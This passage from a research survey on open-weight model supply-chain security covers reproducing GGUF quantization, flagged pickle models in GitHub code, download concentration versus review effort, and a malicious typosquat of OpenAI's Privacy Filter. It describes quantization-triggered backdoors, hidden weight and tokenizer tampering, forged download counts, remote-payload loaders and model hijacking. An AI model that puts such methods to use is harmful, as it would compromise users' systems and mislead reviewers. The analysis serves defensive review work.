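Format conversion should change much less. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked one conversion by repeating it. They converted the developer's original weights for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to a full-precision GGUF file, using the same converter version as the publisher of the GGUF version, and the result was bit-for-bit identical to the published file. A newer version of the converter produced the same weights but different metadata, so the hash of the whole file would not have matched. Comparing the hashes of the individual weight tensors avoids this problem.

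This is good evidence that reviewers can check conversions exactly, but it comes from a single repository. A conversion also changes which software loads the model. Converting a pickle file to safetensors removes the code that could run on loading, while converting safetensors to GGUF exposes the user to any bugs in llama.cpp's GGUF loader. The new file may also contain a chat template that was not in the original.

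### Why compressed models are hard to trace

Many people who run models on their own computers use a compressed version made by someone other than the developer. These versions store each weight in fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16. In the common GGUF formats, a program divides the weights into blocks, chooses a scale for each block, and stores each weight as a small whole number. Multiplying that number by the block's scale gives roughly the original weight.

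Liu and Tsai write the process as

*Q* = *T*(*W*, θ, *C*, *M*; *E*)

where *Q* is the compressed file and *T* is the compression. *W* is the full-precision weights, θ is the recipe, which sets the format of each tensor, and *C* is calibration data showing which weights matter most. *M* is the tokenizer, template and other metadata. *E* is the environment, including the software version, the compiler and the type of processor. If a publisher discloses all five, anyone can repeat the compression and compare the results. A signature on *W* is not enough, because it does not show which *Q* came from it. A signature on *Q* only shows who published *Q*.

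In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories, of which 198 had files they could assess. None recorded the full environment. GGUF has no field for it, and only 19 of the model cards (the publishers' descriptions) named the llama.cpp version.

These models are more traceable than the result of 0 out of 198 suggests, because the weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of them. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each of four repositories. Using only the details on the model cards, they could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files. After supplying the missing recipe and one compiler setting, they reproduced seven of the eight files exactly on one type of processor and five on another. All four repositories belonged to the same publisher, who discloses more than most, so other publishers' files may be harder to reproduce.

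The compiler setting matters because it affects rounding. To calculate *a* × *b* + *c*, some processors round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others do both in one step and round once. This tiny difference can make the program choose a different scale for a block and so store different numbers. In a separate test, turning off the one-step calculation made the output identical on both types of processor for all four formats. In the one case that Liu and Tsai tested for quality, the model's average error in predicting text (its perplexity) rose by 0.06%, which they could not distinguish from zero.

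The calibration data was harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recalculated it for one model from the text the publisher had used. None of the 186 entries matched exactly, although the typical difference was only about 0.005%. Compressing the model with the recalculated data changed 141 of its 335 tensors. Publishers therefore have to supply the calibration data itself, not just name the text it came from.

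An approximate comparison is much weaker than an exact one. Liu and Tsai found that someone could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights at random, or about 3 million weights in the 1.5-billion-parameter model they used, and the changes would look like ordinary differences between computers. A targeted change to the table that turns tokens into numbers also went undetected.

Even an exact match proves only that the publisher compressed the model as claimed. An attacker can prepare full-precision weights that behave well in tests and misbehave only after compression, so everyone who follows the recipe will get the same harmful file. A reviewer should therefore test the compressed version that people will run, even if they have already tested the original and know exactly how the publisher compressed it.

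### Flagged models in public code

A warning about a model matters only if people use the model, so Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure how much people used the 16,977 models that Protect AI's database listed as flagged in January 2026. They searched public code on GitHub for each model's exact name. They also looked for derivatives and for Spaces, which are web applications hosted on Hugging Face.

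| Where they looked | Flagged models that appeared | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 code repositories |
| Repositories that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Derivatives on Hugging Face | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 Spaces |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that vulnerable models are deeply embedded in the ecosystem. Their search found that flagged models' names are common in public code, but a name can appear in a file for many reasons. The most frequently mentioned model, `hf-internal-testing/tiny-random-OnnxStableDiffusionPipeline`, appeared 976 times in 350 repositories. Hugging Face made it for testing software, and developers mainly use it for that, as the researchers acknowledge. A name may also be in code that never runs. But the search missed all private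 code and any names that a program puts together while running, so it may also have overlooked real uses.

Four models account for 206 of the study's 419 derivatives, and YOLO11 accounts for 100 of those. Scanners flag YOLO11 for its harmless use of `getattr`, so about a quarter of the derivatives come from a model that was flagged by mistake.

### The case of lxyuan's sentiment model

The study's main example is `lxyuan/distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student`, a model that classifies text as positive or negative. It had more than 655,000 downloads, and Protect AI had flagged it because loading its pickle file could run code. Apart from test models, it was the most widely used model in the study, with 594 mentions in 449 repositories. It also appeared in 82 Spaces, and five of the repositories published container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run.

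One of the projects, the office automation tool activepieces, names the model in its Hugging Face plugin and publishes container images built from that code. Nguyen and colleagues treat this as the model spreading into production software. But the plugin is written in TypeScript, which cannot load a pickle file without extra tools. The plugin probably sends the text to Hugging Face's servers and receives the answer, in which case the flagged file never reaches the user's computer.

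The model also had 24 fine-tuned derivatives. Only four had moved to safetensors, while the others kept the older pickle format, which can contain code. Hugging Face had not scanned most of them, but several had pickle warnings. This is better evidence that a problem can spread, because people who load these derivatives may be opening pickle files. Still, the derivatives had only 11,925 downloads in total, less than 2% of the original's.

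The flag also does not prove that lxyuan's model is malicious. Nguyen and colleagues refer at one point to confirmed malicious artifacts, but Protect AI also flags harmless code. The study provides no evidence that this file has harmed anyone or that its author intended harm.

### How developers load these models

To find out what happens after a model's name appears in a program, Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out test files. They replaced every flagged name with the same marker and converted each file into a graph of how data and decisions move through the code. An algorithm then searched for the most common structures around the marker. It found 809 patterns, which the researchers reduced to 195 and sorted into four groups:

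- **Direct usage:** The developer passes the name straight to a function that downloads or loads the model. One project did this with `trust_remote_code` turned on.
- **Local propagation:** The program first stores the name in a variable or uses it to build a file path. One project downloaded a file this way and opened it with joblib, which can run code. This group covered the most frameworks.
- **Method propagation:** The name passes through a function that the developer wrote, so a reader of the final loading step no longer sees which model it is. The researchers found this only in code for Ultralytics and Diffusers.
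- **Condition-guarded propagation:** The program loads the model only if some condition holds, for example if there is no saved copy. One project in this group loaded the file with PyTorch's `weights_only` protection turned off.

None of the patterns checked the model's hash, signature or origin. The conditions in the last group only determined which model to load or whether to download it.

This result is plausible, since fewer than 2% of models had signed commits in the earlier studies and most developers would have had no signature to check. But the method could easily have missed some precautions. The algorithm kept only the 50 most common patterns for each framework, so a check that few developers use would not appear. The researchers also removed most fixed text from the graphs, except the flagged names. That would have removed the commit identifier that pins a model to one version,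 so the study can't show how many developers pinned their models, although pinning is one of the main precautions that Hugging Face recommends. The method might also miss checks that a company runs in a separate step before the program starts.

The researchers then looked for code that loads a flagged model in a way that matches the reason for the flag. They found 553 cases, involving at most 289 models. This is much stronger evidence than a matching name, but it probably still overstates the danger. Of the 533 cases that involved pickle or similar formats, 261 counted as unsafe because the developer had either turned off a protection or not asked for it. But current versions of PyTorch and Transformers often apply these protections by default, so some programs that don't ask for them may still be safe. The 48 cases in which the developer had turned on `trust_remote_code` are more worrying,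 because the developer deliberately allowed the repository's code to run.

Nguyen and colleagues did not run any of the programs, which would have been slow and risky, so they do not claim that any particular one is exploitable. To confirm that a program is exposed, one would need to know which commit it downloads, which files from that commit the library opens, and what the flagged instructions in those files do. The model's name is not enough to establish any of this, and Protect AI's report on lxyuan's model covers only one commit.

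The study also found that many frameworks rely on the same few functions to download models, especially `hf_hub_download`. The researchers suggest that these functions show a warning when a program requests a flagged model. This would reach people who never open the model's web page, and the hub already has the scan results. With the current flags, though, everyone who downloads YOLO11 would probably get a warning too, and many would learn to ignore it.

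## How review effort compares with adoption

Reviewers don't have time to examine three million model repositories closely, so they have to choose among them. One way to judge their choices is to compare the effort spent on each model or library with its adoption, meaning how widely people use it, though both are hard to measure.

### Measuring adoption

Most studies of adoption count downloads. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub picks one file per model, usually `config.json`, and counts each request for it, including requests only for information about the file. Counting every file would make large models look more popular than they are, since a model may consist of dozens of files. The hub does count every GGUF file, however, so someone who copies a GGUF repository with ten compressed versions adds ten downloads.

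The download figures Hugging Face gives publishers include repeat requests by the same user, many of them made by software. For example, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) points out that vLLM's automated tests keep downloading OPT-125M, a small older model that few people still use.

Download counts can also be too low. A company may download a model once, copy it to its own servers and use it for millions of customers. Other people get the same model from another hub, such as ModelScope. According to a reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, a model can show no downloads if its repository has no `config.json` or if users' programs fetch only the weights. All-time totals sometimes go down, as users noticed in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, and nobody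 in the thread could tell whether this was a correction or a bug.

Longpre and colleagues, some of whom work at Hugging Face, used the hub's internal records to produce better figures. They counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 total downloads. In some analyses, they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because so many of these come from outdated software that never uses the model. Excluding these downloads is reasonable for measuring popularity, but it could hide a security risk. If an automated system loads a malicious pickle file, the file's code runs even if nobody uses the model, and such systems often have access to passwords and keys.

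Another measure of adoption is the number of derivatives developers build from a model. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, or over 200,000 if it included every model tagged "Qwen". A later Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448. These figures depend on what counts as a derivative and on whether publishers name the parent model. They are also easy to inflate. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted only derivatives with more than five downloads, but spam still distorted its figures for June 2024.

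Researchers can also count mentions in public code, but many of these may not be real uses, as the GitHub search for flagged models showed.

Lambert and Brand also used data from OpenRouter, a service that runs models for other companies and records how much text each one processes, which is closer to real use than downloads are. They report that the measures mostly agree, with some large exceptions. Meta's Llama models had the second-highest total downloads in March 2026, although they had dropped out of OpenRouter's monthly top ten for open models by August 2025. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash handled 27.2% of the top ten's text in January 2026, a month after its release, without a similar share of downloads. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter but decided that its users and its selection of models were too limited.

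### Measuring review effort

Review effort is harder to measure than adoption because much of it is private. The public figures mainly cover four kinds of work:

| Measure | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions by April 2025 | A scan may take less than a second, and the scanner may not support the format |
| Audit time | Trail of Bits spent two person-weeks on safetensors in 2023 | The hours apply to one version and do not show what the auditors missed |
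| Bounty reports | huntr had received more than 200 reports about model files by April 2025 | The number depends on the payments, the rules and how many faults there are to find |
| Published tests | CAISI published its tests of GLM-5.2 in July 2026 | Private tests don't appear, and public ones may leave out important risks |

It makes more sense to compare each kind of review with adoption separately than to combine them. Adding these figures together would make no sense, because millions of scans would outweigh a handful of audits. Converting everything to hours would be only a little better, because an hour of reading llama.cpp's file loader and an hour of asking a model dangerous questions protect users from different things.

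### How concentrated downloads are

Longpre and colleagues studied 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. They took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, which gave 2,875 different models because many stayed on the list week after week. Those models made up about 0.15% of the 1.88 million models on the hub but accounted for 49.6% of all downloads.

Hugging Face's report attributes the same 49.6% to the top 200 models. The match suggests that Hugging Face mistook the 200 models chosen each week for 200 models in total, so the paper's figure is better.

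Newer counts show an even greater concentration. TheCUBE Research reports that 1.5% of repositories receive 99.2% of downloads, while 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. In the data from Longpre and colleagues, about 55% of models had fewer than 200 downloads, but they accounted for 2.4% of the total. Automated requests may explain some of this difference, because they tend to go to popular models and Longpre and colleagues partly removed them. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* covers only the 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July 2026. Even within this group, the top 100 received 53.4% of the downloads.

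This concentration makes careful review seem much more feasible. Spending four hours on each of the 2,875 models would take 11,500 hours, which is about six years of full-time work for one person or six months for a team of twelve. Four hours is short for a model review, but it is enough to read the configuration, the template and any bundled code.

A list like this goes out of date quickly. Google, Meta and OpenAI together received 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022, but by 2025 their share was small. In the year to August 2025, two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Qwen, received 14% of downloads.

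Many people download models from someone other than the developer. Three groups that mostly convert and compress other people's models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's account. A reviewer who checked only DeepSeek's original files would miss the converted files that many users run.

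Lambert and Brand studied a narrower group of about 1,500 language models. By March 2026, Qwen models had 942.1 million of the group's 2.04 billion downloads, or about 46%. Their report also gives a total of over 3 billion, which would reduce Qwen's share to less than a third. In February 2026 alone, Qwen models had 153.6 million downloads, more than twice the combined total for the next eight organisations.

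Small models, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters, received about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. The DeepSeek and Kimi models that CAISI has tested are much larger; DeepSeek-R1, for instance, has 671 billion. Choosing large models makes sense for studying dangerous capabilities, which they are more likely to have. It makes less sense for studying hijacking, because a small model that reads a company's email can also follow an attacker's instructions.

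### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found a malicious imitation on Hugging Face named `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. The imitation copied the real model's description almost word for word but added instructions to run `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on other systems.

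The script began with a fake model and printed fake training progress. It then fetched a command from a public website for sharing text and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, the command led to a program that stole passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. On Mac and Linux, it failed silently. Because the command was on another website, the attacker could change it without changing the repository, and a scan of the repository's files would not have covered the final program.

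The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer concluded that these numbers were "almost certainly artificially inflated". Its evidence on the likes is strong, since 657 of the 667 accounts had names that followed one of two patterns, one of which was a first name, a last name and three digits.

HiddenLayer published no similar evidence about the downloads, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* repeats HiddenLayer's claim without checking it independently. Some downloads may have been real, since OpenAI's release was recent and the imitation was at the top of the trending list. But forging them would have been easy. The total averages about four a second, and under the hub's published rules a single computer could produce that many by repeatedly requesting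 `config.json`. Counting one download per user per day, as Longpre and colleagues did, would make forgery harder, though an attacker with many accounts or internet addresses might still manage it.

Forged popularity can also work against the attacker by drawing the attention of security researchers. HiddenLayer found the fake Privacy Filter on the day it was trending. Accounts that had liked the fake model also followed the account `anthfu`, which led HiddenLayer to six more repositories with nearly the same script. Those six, with names such as `anthfu/DeepSeek-V4-Pro`, had been online since 24 April, almost two weeks longer than the fake Privacy Filter. HiddenLayer reports no unusual download counts for them. The attacker's less conspicuous repositories seem to have lasted longer here, though one case doesn't prove much.

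### Two ways to calculate coverage

Coverage is the share of models that someone has reviewed. There are two ways to calculate it:

Plain coverage = reviewed models ÷ all models

Download-weighted coverage = downloads of reviewed models ÷ downloads of all models

Suppose a hub has ten models, one of which gets 90% of downloads. If reviewers check only that model, plain coverage is 10% and weighted coverage is 90%. If they check the other nine instead, the two figures swap.

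Weighted coverage is usually the better guide to how many users benefit from a review, but it depends on accurate download counts. Suppose an attacker uploads an eleventh model and gives it 100 fake downloads. The reviewed model now has 90 of 200 downloads, so weighted coverage falls from 90% to 45%, although nobody's protection has changed. Plain coverage falls only from 10% to about 9%. Fake downloads can also raise weighted coverage if they go to a model that has already passed review.

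Derivatives cause a similar problem. Some analyses by Longpre and colleagues credit a derivative's downloads to its base model. This is a fair way to measure a developer's influence, but it would exaggerate review coverage. If a reviewed base model has 60 downloads and its unreviewed derivatives have 30, all 90 would count as reviewed. Each file should therefore count separately unless a reviewer has shown that the base model's findings also apply to the derivative.

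Coverage also depends on what counts as a review. Nearly every file on a hub may have been scanned for malware, while hardly any have been tested for backdoors, so a single coverage figure for "security review" would hide the difference.

### Popular files without a scan result

The survey by Qin and colleagues covered 10,023 repositories, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 contained pickle-based files, 9,544 in total. Hugging Face had a valid pickle-scan result for 8,859 of the files (92.8%) and none for the other 685.

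The most popular model with an unscanned pickle file came from IBM's Granite account and had 2.6 million monthly downloads, compared with 7.2 million for the most popular model with a "safe" file, which came from OpenAI. Popular models from well-known publishers were therefore not always scanned.

The hub counts downloads for the whole repository, so the 2.6 million downloads may include many by users who loaded safetensors weights instead of an unscanned pickle file. The researchers' manual inspection found no attack, so the missing scans do not appear to have hidden one.

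The published totals don't include downloads for each file, so they can't be used to calculate coverage weighted by downloads. The average repository with pickle files had about ten of them, so a few repositories with an unsupported format could account for many of the missing results. The survey also leaves out older and less popular models, so it doesn't show whether 7.2% is higher or lower than the share among repositories with few downloads.

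### Widely used components and their reviews

The next table compares adoption with independent public security reviews. It leaves out developers' tests of their own models and experiments that used a model only to demonstrate an attack. The May 2026 figures are total downloads reported by Lambert and Brand.

| Library or model | Adoption | Independent public reviews identified |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | More than 3 million downloads of its three most popular versions in three weeks, March 2025 | Code reading by Digregorio and colleagues, who found three flaws |
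| llama.cpp | About 180,000 repositories with GGUF files, April 2026 | Four hours of reading by Ada Logics; Cyera's search, which found ten vulnerabilities |
| `all-MiniLM-L6-v2` | 255.4 million downloads, July 2026 | None |
| `Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct` | 206.8 million downloads, May 2026 | None |
| `Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct` | 152.4 million downloads, May 2026 | None |
| `gpt-oss-20b` | 68.3 million downloads, May 2026 | CAISI used gpt-oss for comparison in September 2025, but the size it tested is unclear |
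| `DeepSeek-R1` | 24.8 million downloads, May 2026 | CAISI's hijacking and jailbreak tests, September 2025 |
| `Kimi-K2.5` | 11.7 million downloads, May 2026 | None, but CAISI has tested Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K3 |
| `Bingsu/adetailer` | 2.9% of downloads in the first year after a model's creation, June 2020 to September 2025 | Mend.io's manual check of one flagged file |

A model marked "None" may still have been reviewed. A company may have paid for an audit without publishing it, and the table may be missing some published reviews. Missing reviews are particularly likely for Llama, which researchers use in many experiments. The files have probably also had automatic scans, which the table does not count.

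The adoption figures are not directly comparable either. The number of repositories with GGUF files is not the number of llama.cpp users, and Friedman's figure for `all-MiniLM-L6-v2` comes from a different count than the May figures.

Even so, the table suggests that downloads don't determine which models get independent tests. `DeepSeek-R1` has about an eighth as many downloads as `Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct`, but the US government has tested it for hijacking and jailbreaks. R1 is much more capable and attracted a lot of public attention. `Bingsu/adetailer`, a set of files for detecting objects in images, apparently got its manual check because a scanner had flagged it.

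None of the main adoption studies measures review effort. Longpre and colleagues count downloads but not reviews, as do Lambert and Brand. Protect AI publishes scan totals but does not weight them by downloads. The survey by Qin and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison, but it covers only one kind of scan and only popular repositories. A proper comparison would list the most used versions of each model and library, and record the kind, date and hours of every review. Companies would have to disclose that a private audit took place, even if they kept the findings secret.

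### Popular models or new uploads first

The main reason to audit popular models and libraries first is that each hour of work protects more people. The accounts that publish them are also valuable targets, because an attacker with a stolen access token doesn't have to persuade anyone to try an unknown model.

But ranking models by past downloads leaves out the newest ones, which can spread quickly. `Qwen3.5-4B` had 166,000 downloads 7 days after its release, 2.4 million after 30 and 6.3 million after 60. A review that started when the model first appeared near the top of a monthly list would have come too late for millions of downloads. Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately, with a mean engagement period of about six weeks. Reviewers may therefore do better to predict which releases will be popular, for example from the developer's earlier models,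 and ask for access before release.

The case for starting with new, obscure uploads is that researchers have found most of the deliberately malicious files there. The remote-control program among the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found had only 108 downloads after three days, and the five models from the Malspark scan had 2,428 in total. A well-known developer is much less likely to upload malware on purpose. An attacker also doesn't need many victims if one is a bank, and can send the bank a direct link to a repository that nobody else has noticed.

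Models with fewer than 200 downloads could account for most malicious downloads, even though they make up only 2.4% of all downloads in the data from Longpre and colleagues. If a download of one of these models were 100 times as likely to be malicious as a download of a more popular one, that 2.4% would contain more than twice as many malicious downloads as the other 97.6%. The figure of 100 is hypothetical, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of the real one.

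A hub can both scan every new upload and audit libraries, because scanning mainly takes computer time, while auditing a library takes weeks of an expert's time. The two compete for experts' time mainly when a scanner produces so many warnings that the experts have to spend their days checking them.

It seems best to scan everything at upload and devote most human review to shared libraries and widely used models. Reviewers should also look quickly at any new repository whose downloads suddenly rise. The fake Privacy Filter's downloads, real or not, would have met that condition within hours. Anyone who then opened `loader.py` would have had good reason to be suspicious.

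### Comparing an audit with a scan

A simple formula can help to decide how to divide a budget:

Benefit per unit of cost = (users × chance of harm × share prevented) ÷ cost

Here, the chance of harm is the probability that a user suffers an attack if nobody does the review. The share prevented is the proportion of those attacks that the review would stop.

Suppose an organisation is choosing between a deep audit of one library and a cheap scan of 100,000 small repositories. The figures here are invented, though those for the scan follow some of the earlier results. About 3 in 10,000 repositories are malicious, and a third of their users run the harmful part, so a user's chance of harm is 1 in 10,000. For simplicity, the library's users face the same chance. The scan costs $1,000, and an employee who earns $60 an hour spends ten minutes on each false warning.

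| Option | Users | Share prevented | Attacks prevented | Cost | Attacks prevented per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of a library | 1,000,000 | 50% | 50 | $100,000 | 0.5 |
| Scan with 0.7% false positives | 2,000,000 | 60% | 120 | $8,000 | 15 |
| Scan with 25% false positives | 2,000,000 | 60% | 120 | $251,000 | 0.5 |

The precise scanner does 30 times as well as the audit. The imprecise scanner catches the same attacks but does no better than the audit, because someone has to check about 25,000 false warnings, compared with 700 for the precise scanner. An organisation that can only afford to run an imprecise scanner might therefore do just as well with an audit.

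The number of users matters as much as the scanner's precision. If the library had 30 million users instead of 1 million, the audit would also prevent 15 attacks per $1,000.

The chance of harm is the hardest figure to estimate. For small repositories, reviewers can at least count the malicious files that scanners find. For a library, they would have to guess whether an attacker will find a particular fault and use it before users install the fix. If the chance of harm to the library's users were 1 in 100,000, the audit would do ten times worse than the table shows.

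The share prevented should include only attacks that existing checks would miss. Another scanner may add very little if several have already checked the same file, but the first careful review of a library's file loader could add a lot. The formula also counts every attack equally, so an organisation worried about rare but very damaging attacks would have to weight each attack by the damage it would probably cause.

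The benefits of an audit can also last longer than those of a scan. The hub gains more than 2,000 repositories a day, so another 100,000 would need scanning within 50 days. Fixes from an audit can protect users for years, provided that users install the new version and later code changes do not reintroduce the same faults.
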